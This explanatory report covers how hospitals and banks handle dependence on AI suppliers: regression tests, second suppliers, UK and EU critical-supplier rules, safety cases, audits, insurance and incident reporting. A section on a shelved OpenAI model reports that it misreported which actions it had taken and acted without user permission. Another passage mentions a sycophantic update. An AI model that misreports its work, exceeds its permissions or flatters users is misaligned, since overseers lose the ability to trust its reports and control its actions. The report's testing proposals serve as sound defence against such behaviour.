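Regression tests run the same cases through the old and new versions to find what has got worse. Testers should compare the results case by case, because a new version with a higher total score may still fail ten cases that the old one passed, all involving children's doses. They also need to run the old version several times to learn how much its results normally vary.

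Running the tests daily can reveal changes that the supplier hasn't announced, but faults that affect few requests are easy to miss. When 0.8% of Claude requests were going to the wrong servers, a daily test of 100 cases would have had about a 55% chance of sending at least one request there, and the answer might still have looked fine. Most of the effort goes into choosing cases, writing down acceptable answers and updating both when the job changes.

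A second supplier is useful only if the organisation has tested that supplier's model with its own instructions, data and tools. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, so staff have to maintain two set-ups. Sending perhaps 5% of ordinary work to the second supplier keeps the second set-up working and shows how it performs. The organisation may also need to pay for reserved capacity with that supplier. A cheaper option is to rent the same model through a second cloud, which helps with outages and some commercial disputes but does not reduce the model's errors.

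Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Once a hospital has a copy on its own servers, no supplier can alter it or switch it off. However, the hospital must then secure and maintain those servers itself, and the main danger becomes a fire or power cut on its own premises. The model may also be less capable than the one it replaces. If a standby system costs £100,000 a year and runs only during a main supplier's 44 hours of downtime, each hour of use costs about £2,300. That price may be low for a hospital group that would otherwise send patients home and far too high for an office that could wait until the afternoon.

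Manual fallback works for any model and any supplier because it depends on neither. It requires keeping enough people who can do the job and giving them regular practice. It is much better suited to the 4.6 hours a year when two suppliers are down together than to a withdrawal that takes three months to deal with, because staff would tire over that time and start making errors.

An exit plan combines these measures into a timetable for leaving a supplier. Under EU and UK rules, financial firms are already expected to have such plans for important outsourced services, including for a sudden exit after a supplier fails. A useful plan states who can decide to leave, where the replacement will come from, how the firm will retrieve its data and logs, and how long each step takes. If a bank needs 12 weeks to test another model and gets the five days' notice that Windsurf got, it has to find another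 way to do the work for more than 11 weeks. Moving one department as a trial would show whether 12 weeks is realistic. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the British technology trade body techUK, calls on financial firms to keep investing in planning for substitution and mapping their dependencies, and on technology providers to be more transparent.

### Powers over critical suppliers to finance

A bank can check its own contracts but cannot see how many other banks depend on the same supplier. The UK Treasury can therefore designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then oversee them jointly.

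These powers were still unused in April 2026. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that Parliament's Treasury Committee had criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime by the end of the year. The first designations took effect on July 13 and covered the relevant subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury estimated that two-thirds of UK firms relied on the same few cloud companies, according to The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* (2026). *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reported that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on November 17, bringing the total to nine.

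Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. Google and Microsoft are harder to classify because both develop models and rent them out through their clouds. Oversight covers only specific services that the financial system depends on, so it would cover a hosted model only if hosting that model counted as one of those services. A bank therefore can't assume that its model is supervised just because the supplier is on the list.

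Designated suppliers must run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. They must also follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles that already bind financial firms. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says oversight is limited to the resilience of the services they provide, and designation is not the same as authorisation. Firms remain responsible for their own due diligence and contingency plans.

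The regime therefore fits outages much better than shared errors. If a designated cloud goes down, the regulators can ask why and demand better preparation. If a model on that cloud gives forty banks the same wrong summary of a new law, the service may still have met every resilience target, because it stayed available. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* does list third-party model providers among the concentration risks that its AI Consortium, a forum with industry, is examining.

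The EU acted earlier under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Three EU financial regulators can jointly name technology providers as critical and supervise them directly. They named 19 in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). The regulators can fine a provider that refuses to supply information or allow an inspection. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* mentions IBM, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services among the others. The list doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic either, but it does include the cloud providers that many European banks use to access their models.

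### What healthcare has instead

Healthcare has no equivalent of these financial regimes, but it has had serious failures at shared suppliers. In 2024 criminals attacked a company that tested blood for NHS hospitals in London, disrupting more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, according to the UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement Command Paper*. In the same year, an attack on Change Healthcare, which processed insurance claims for much of the US health system, left many pharmacies and clinics unable to bill for weeks. Many hospitals relied on each company for essential work, though neither supplied language models.

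The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in its final parliamentary stages in late October 2026, would let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services, including health. DAC Beachcroft points out that the bill's explanatory notes give a pathology laboratory as an example. Smith argues that, under a late government amendment, a model and its developer could count as a critical supplier to an energy company or data centre that uses the model. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital, but Smith is a commentator interpreting a clause that no court has tested. The bill is mainly about cyber security, so it would be poorly suited to failures such as a model leaving out allergies because of an ordinary update.

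Federal rules on health information require US hospitals, and companies that handle patient data for them, to have plans to protect that data and keep critical processes running in an emergency. These requirements don't give any regulator an overview of how many hospitals rely on the same model. A hospital can find out whether its AI scribe's vendor has a second model supplier only by asking, and it should get the answer written into the contract.

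### Whether a few large suppliers are safer

Large suppliers can afford better security teams, more spare data centres and more testing than small ones. They can also fix a fault for all their customers at once, and regulators can supervise nine companies more thoroughly than 900. When a model has millions of users, they notice some faults quickly, as they did when an OpenAI update made its model sycophantic. Spreading customers across many weak suppliers could easily cause more failures in total.

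Suppose 1,000 hospitals use one large supplier that is down for 20 hours a year, so together they lose 20,000 hours of service. If they used 50 small suppliers, each down for 40 hours a year at different times, they would lose 40,000. The large supplier is better unless an hour without the model does more than twice as much harm when every hospital loses it at once.

If a shared model supplier fails, hospitals using it for an AI scribe probably suffer no more harm each than they would in separate outages, because a doctor can write notes by hand whether or not other hospitals are doing the same. A shared outage could be much more harmful than separate ones for a system that directs ambulances to hospitals with free beds, because neighbouring hospitals are the fallback. The added harm could also be high in payments, where one bank's failure to pay leaves others short of money.

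British lawmakers have debated an amendment that would have capped the number of customers a managed service provider (a company that runs other organisations' IT) could serve, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A cap would limit how many customers one failure could affect, but it could force customers to move to less secure companies. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan told the committee that size is an imperfect proxy for risk (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026). The example of the London blood-testing company supports his point, since it was tiny compared with Amazon or Microsoft.

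The case for large suppliers is weaker when the concern is wrong answers rather than outages. If fifty small vendors all rent one model, their products will make much the same errors. Even fifty separately trained models would share some mistakes, so breaking up the market would help less than one might expect from the number of companies. Customers can do more by checking important answers against something other than a language model, such as a drug database or the patient.

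Large suppliers also have an advantage only if customers can leave when necessary. Wraight describes a techUK report that makes the related argument that UK finance doesn't need to own its technology as long as it has capability, control and choice. That is a reasonable test, although techUK represents technology companies. A bank with only a contract clause doesn't know whether it has a choice until it has tried switching, for example by moving one department to another model and back.

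## What audits, certificates and safety cases can prove

A hospital that asks an AI vendor to show that its product is safe may receive a description of the model, a certificate covering the vendor's management, and a promise to pay for certain losses. These documents can all be accurate without showing whether the product will do acceptably little harm on the hospital's own wards.

### Eight kinds of evidence

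| Evidence | Who issues it | Who usually pays | What it covers | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Model supplier | Supplier | One model version at launch | No date; the next version makes it obsolete |
| Benchmark result | Whoever runs the test | Tester or supplier | A model's score on fixed tasks | No date; the same applies |
| Audit | Outside auditor | The audited company | Whatever the contract specifies | Describes one date or period |
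| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification body | The certified company | How an organisation manages AI | Usually after three years, with yearly checks |
| Product conformity assessment | Manufacturer or an outside body | Manufacturer | One product for its stated purpose | Up to four or five years for outside certificates under the EU AI Act |
| Security attestation, such as SOC 2 | Accounting firm | The vendor | Security controls, often over 3 to 12 months | No formal date; buyers usually want a new one each year |
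| Insurance policy | Insurer | The policyholder | Listed financial losses | Usually after a year |
| Safety case | Organisation responsible for the system | The same organisation | One use in one setting | When one of its assumptions stops being true |

A system card describes the risks that matter most to the supplier, which may not be the buyer's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra starts with the model's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws, which reached the company's "Critical" threshold. That finding matters to the public, but a hospital can't use it to work out how often the model leaves out a drug allergy. System cards are also hard to compare. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST has drafted common templates for documenting models and datasets, but these are still at an early stage.

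ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. A certified company has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems it finds, but the standard sets no maximum error rate for any product. Buyers should also read vendors' wording closely, because a company can write a document informed by the standard, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, without holding a certificate.

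### The model that OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at completing hard tasks without help, but less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to proceed without the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The two problems may be connected to the improvement. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance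 this against unauthorised behaviour.

The supplier's own check could therefore stop a launch that was only weeks away, at a real commercial cost. It found problems that OpenAI had tests for, but OpenAI had no test for the sycophancy that reached ChatGPT's users in 2025. Customers could not have run this check because they did not have the model yet.

The decision to reject one model shows customers that the check sometimes works, but not what share of unsafe models it stops. The news reports don't give the pass mark or say how narrowly earlier models passed. A model can also pass OpenAI's tests and still write bad discharge summaries.

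A more capable version of a model can report its own actions less truthfully than the previous one, so customers should test for this after each update. For example, if a hospital's agent drafts discharge summaries and emails them to family doctors, staff could make a test mail server reject 20 emails and count how many the agent reports as sent.

### A safety case for discharge summaries

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that the argument in a safety case has to be defensible as well as structured. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power have long used safety cases. A safety case can include all of the other seven kinds of evidence, but its author has to explain why they support the conclusion.

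Suppose a hospital uses an LLM to draft discharge summaries, which tell the patient's family doctor what happened and which medicines to continue. Physicians correct and sign the drafts. The top claim might be:

*On the adult medical wards, summaries drafted with version 4 of the product and signed by a physician contain no more serious errors than summaries physicians write themselves, and the wards can discharge patients safely when the product is down.*

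| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed summaries are at least as safe as handwritten ones | Reviewers compared 400 of each with the full record; 10 drafted and 24 handwritten ones had a serious error | Future patients resemble those in the sample | A repeat check finds more errors in the drafted summaries |
| Physicians catch most serious faults in drafts | They caught 40 of 50 planted faults | They have as much time as during the test | The time spent on each draft halves |
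| The model receives the current medicines list | Staff made 200 last-minute changes to test records, and all reached the model | The record system keeps working as it did in the test | A draft lists a medicine that a doctor stopped that morning |
| The hospital will notice changes to the model | The contract requires notice, and staff run 100 fixed cases every day | The vendor learns of its own supplier's changes | Outputs shift without any notice |
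| The wards can manage without the product | On a trial day without it, staff sent 95% of summaries on time | Staffing stays the same | A later trial day fails |

The evidence for the first subclaim is fairly strong. The error rates are 2.5% and 6%, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 to 6.3 percentage points. But the sample is far too small to compare very rare errors. It may also include too few patients from some groups. If 3% of patients needed an interpreter, for example, it would include only about 12 drafted summaries for them. The hospital could check more summaries for these patients, or exclude them from the claim and have physicians write their summaries from scratch.

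The people who count errors should not work for the vendor or the project team, because Penda's own audit differed widely from the outside panel's review.

A safety case can also be a formality. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft before one of the planes caught fire in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the safety case had missed key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of service. A hospital could make the same mistake by assuming a product is safe because it has been popular for three years. It helps to write down which findings would defeat the safety case before anyone collects evidence, and to ask someone with no stake in the launch to look for them.

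### What an update does to the case

If the vendor announces that version 5 will use a new model, the hospital has no safety case for the version it is about to run, because the top claim is about version 4. But it doesn't have to build the new case from nothing.

The 400 drafted summaries are now evidence about an old version. The 24 errors in the handwritten summaries are still a valid baseline if the same kinds of patients and physicians are involved. The catch rate is also in doubt because physicians may have learned to look for version 4's typical mistakes. If version 5 invents fewer findings but omits more medicines, they may catch fewer of its faults. The test of the medicines list is still valid if the vendor hasn't changed the connection, but staff should check that the new model uses the list correctly. The new version doesn't affect the results of the trial day without the product.

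The hospital can run both versions on stored cases, have reviewers check the differences, and plant a new set of faults for the physicians to find. Until these checks are done, it stays on version 4 if the contract allows. Otherwise, it may have to choose between an untested product and handwritten summaries. The trial day shows whether writing summaries by hand is realistic.

Unannounced changes are worse because the safety case still looks valid. The case needs an owner who compares the daily test results with its assumptions and can withdraw it when one fails.

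OpenAI has begun to apply safety cases to training its own models. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the GPT-6.1 Astra news, calls them an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each level of capability brings new complexity. A hospital's task is easier in one respect, because its safety case needs to cover only one use.

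### "Certified supplier, validated model, trained reviewer"

A shorter argument often takes the place of a safety case:

1. The supplier is certified.
2. The model is validated.
3. A trained person reviews every output.
4. Therefore the deployment is assured.

The first premise is about management, but a well-managed company can still make a poor product, and a dishonest one can hide a bad product from its assessors. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certification body TÜV Rheinland was approving its quality system. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a body had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine the devices unless it had evidence of a problem. Buyers should also check whose certificate they have, because the model supplier's certificate doesn't cover the software vendor that wrote the model's instructions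 and connected it to the patient record.

A claim that a model has been validated is incomplete unless it names the task, the setting and the model version. A model that passes medical exams may be bad at deciding which of the 40 medicines in a patient's record the patient still takes.

Training alone does not make review reliable, as the Pakistani trial showed, and it can't make up for a lack of time or source material.

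Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Suppose the hospital upgrades its record system, and changes to a patient's medicines now take 20 minutes to appear. A doctor stops a blood thinner, and the patient goes home ten minutes later. The model accurately summarises a medicine list that still includes the blood thinner, and the physician carefully checks the draft against the same list and signs it. The family doctor then renews the blood thinner. The supplier is still certified, the model performed as it did in validation, and the reviewer followed the training. Only a test of the whole process, with real timing, would reveal the fault.

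The checks also leave other faults uncovered. The supplier may update the model under its certificate, and the update can make the earlier validation out of date. If an AI scribe invents a diagnosis, the error may be carried from the record into the discharge summary, and comparing the two won't reveal it. A hospital that lets its clerical staff go because the product works well breaks no rule, but it can be left with nobody to do the work if the product fails.

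### Whether audits find faults

Outsiders who test AI products often find faults that the makers missed or did not report. Aim Security found the EchoLeak vulnerability, and independent clinicians found that ChatGPT Health underestimated how urgent emergencies were. These examples are selective, since researchers publish the faults they find. Most also come from people the makers did not hire.

How much a clean audit means depends on how many faults the auditor would have found. Suppose a share *π* of deployments has a serious fault, and an audit detects a share *s* of those faults and raises no false alarms. After a clean audit, the chance of a serious fault is

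$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+1-\pi}$$

If the chance that a system has a fault (*π*) is 30% before an audit, a clean result lowers it to about 15% when the audit detects 60% of faults, but only to 28% when it detects 10%. Nobody has published a reliable value for the share of faults that audits of LLM systems detect (*s*). Regulators or buyers could estimate it by giving auditors systems with planted faults, just as a hospital can test its reviewers.

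Evidence from other industries suggests that *s* depends heavily on who hires the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Judging a language model is harder than measuring smoke and leaves the auditor more discretion, so conflicts of interest could do more damage in AI audits.

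In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors approved false accounts, to warn that audits fail when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients. AI has few leading developers, so an auditor that specialises in them would face this problem. The paper also cites the Boeing 737 MAX, for which regulators had left too much of the certification to the manufacturer.

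### Independent auditing in 2026

Independent audits of leading AI developers hardly existed at the end of 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. The few with more access depended on the developer's goodwill and usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence what they published and when. Most assessments examined a model at one point in time and paid little attention to how the company made decisions.

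The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks was one of the first audits to reach this level. The second level requires more access to non-public information and covers the whole company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing, although the paper openly describes current weaknesses.

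Even an excellent audit of a supplier would leave out much of what a hospital needs to know. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Their framework also deliberately excludes gradual loss of skill and society's growing dependence on AI. An auditor using it could therefore give a supplier the best possible result without considering whether the supplier's customers can still work when the model is down.

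The testing methods auditors would use are also unfinished. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* introduced a draft four-stage method for building custom assessments. ("TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) An organisation starts from its own objectives and chooses "events" and "tools" that produce data about what it wants to measure. For discharge summaries, an event might be drafting 400 of them from past records, and a tool might be a checklist that reviewers use to count missing medicines.

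The NIST framework suits hospitals better than a general benchmark because it begins with the intended use. But two hospitals could follow it and build tests of very different difficulty, so readers would learn little from "tested with the NIST framework" alone. Comments on the framework closed on October 6, and NIST's separate project for a testing standard had reached only a draft outline. Another NIST draft, on automated benchmarks, calls its own best practices preliminary.

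### Insurance and liability

Insurance pays for losses, and it can also encourage companies to prevent them if the insurer inspects the system or charges less for a safer one. Many insurers have instead tried to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the data company Verisk that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional errors. A company may therefore discover only after an accident that its ordinary policy doesn't cover its AI agent.

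Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The startup Armilla offers policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay if a model performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. The startup AIUC combines insurance with a standard for AI agents. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. They also want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions.

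Insurance premiums will reflect risk only where losses lead to claims. An agent that deletes a database produces a large claim with a clear cause. If a patient bleeds because a discharge summary listed a medicine the doctor had stopped, the family may never learn of the error and so never file a claim. An insurer could then charge a hospital little to insure a product that harms many patients.

Courts have only begun to decide who is liable when AI systems cause harm. The Air Canada ruling makes it hard for a company to disown its chatbot's answers, but claims against suppliers are less settled. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a claim proceed that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, could be liable as an agent of the employers using it. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's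 death. Neither ruling decided whether the company was liable.

The EU's new product liability directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products sold after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, and courts can order it to disclose evidence. The directive protects only individuals, so a patient harmed by defective software could use it, but a company that lost its business data would have to rely on its contract.

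### Incident reporting

Incident reports can reveal faults that no single organisation would recognise. If a fault in a discharge product seriously harms one patient per hospital every two years, each hospital sees an isolated mistake, but across 1,000 hospitals the fault harms nearly ten patients a week. To see the pattern, someone has to collect the reports, and each report has to identify the product and version.

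Existing reporting duties cover little of this. Makers of medical devices must report serious harm, but many scribes and summarisers are not medical devices. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people, so a summary that omits a medicine would not count. The EU AI Act sets a similar deadline for serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but that deadline depends on classification rules that the EU has postponed. Most incidents involving medical devices will still fall under the device rules.

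Public incident lists help identify kinds of failure but can't be used to calculate how often they occur. Brundage and colleagues, for example, reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database to check their own categories of risk. Aviation reports are more useful because staff must also report certain near-misses, and rules protect people who report. A hospital could start by recording every serious fault its physicians correct in a model's output before signing it.

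### The EU's high-risk duties and their delay

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Providers must manage risks throughout a system's life, control data quality, keep technical documentation and build in logging. They must also give clear instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and security. Organisations that use a system must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs.

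The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. Standards and national assessment bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected.

| System | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| LLM that scores loan applicants | December 2, 2027 |
| Medical device with an LLM that needs outside assessment | August 2, 2028 |
| Coding agent or office assistant | Usually never, because it isn't high-risk |

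A system can be classed as "high-risk" without an outsider ever checking it. For example, the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance. A bank that builds its own scorer on a rented model would normally be the provider, so it would certify its own system. Where an outside body is involved, the regulation lists generative AI separately from other machine learning, so an assessor approved for one can't assume that its approval covers the other.

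Systems already in use before these dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. If a bank launches an LLM credit scorer in November 2027 and replaces the underlying model in March 2028, it could argue that the design is the same because the inputs, instructions and cut-off haven't changed. A regulator could reply that the model is the most important part of the design. The regulator's argument is stronger if the new model changes many decisions. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch just before the deadline, and perhaps to avoid later improvements.

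The amendment also narrows the definition of "safety component" to exclude software that its maker intends only for convenience or efficiency. Such software is excluded even if a hospital can't discharge patients without it, because the definition depends on the maker's stated purpose.

### Should outside assurance be mandatory?

Buyers can't inspect a supplier's training, security or release decisions, and they can't rely on the supplier's own account alone. One shared audit would also be far cheaper than separate ones. If 1,000 hospitals each paid £200,000 to examine the same supplier, they would spend £200 million in total. Brundage and colleagues note that many industries introduced rigorous checks only after people had died. They want private companies to do the audits under public oversight, partly because governments struggle to keep enough experts. *Safety cases for frontier AI*,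 a 2024 paper, suggests that regulators could use safety cases to judge compliance with future rules.

Industry groups prefer flexible testing standards. In comments on NIST's planned standard, TechNet (2025), a technology trade group, praised the agency for not "mandating prescriptive TEVV methods". Richards (2025), in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, argued for voluntary standards on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. Both groups represent companies that would bear the cost of a mandate, but the EU's experience supports them on timing, since lawmakers there set duties before the standards were ready.

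Delay also causes harm if the new version is better. Suppose a group of hospitals discharges 200,000 patients a year, and a new model would cut the share of summaries with a serious error from 2.5% to 1.5%. An audit that delayed the new model by eight weeks would lead to about 300 serious errors that the model would have prevented. If the new model were worse by the same amount, the audit would prevent about 300 serious errors, provided that it found the problem.

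A mandate can also fail because companies ignore it. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of 391 employers by Wright and colleagues, found published audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether it applies to them, so an outsider can't tell whether the others used no such tool, decided that theirs was outside the law, or didn't comply.

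Compulsory audits are easiest to justify for matters that buyers can't see and that change slowly, such as how a supplier controls updates, protects data and records incidents. Auditing these every year or two wouldn't delay new models. A public body could assign the auditors and pay them from a fund that suppliers finance, as in Gujarat. A full outside audit of every model version is much harder to justify while testing methods are still in draft and few auditors have the necessary skills. Hospitals and banks can compare versions themselves, on their own cases, if suppliers have to announce updates and keep the old version available long enough.
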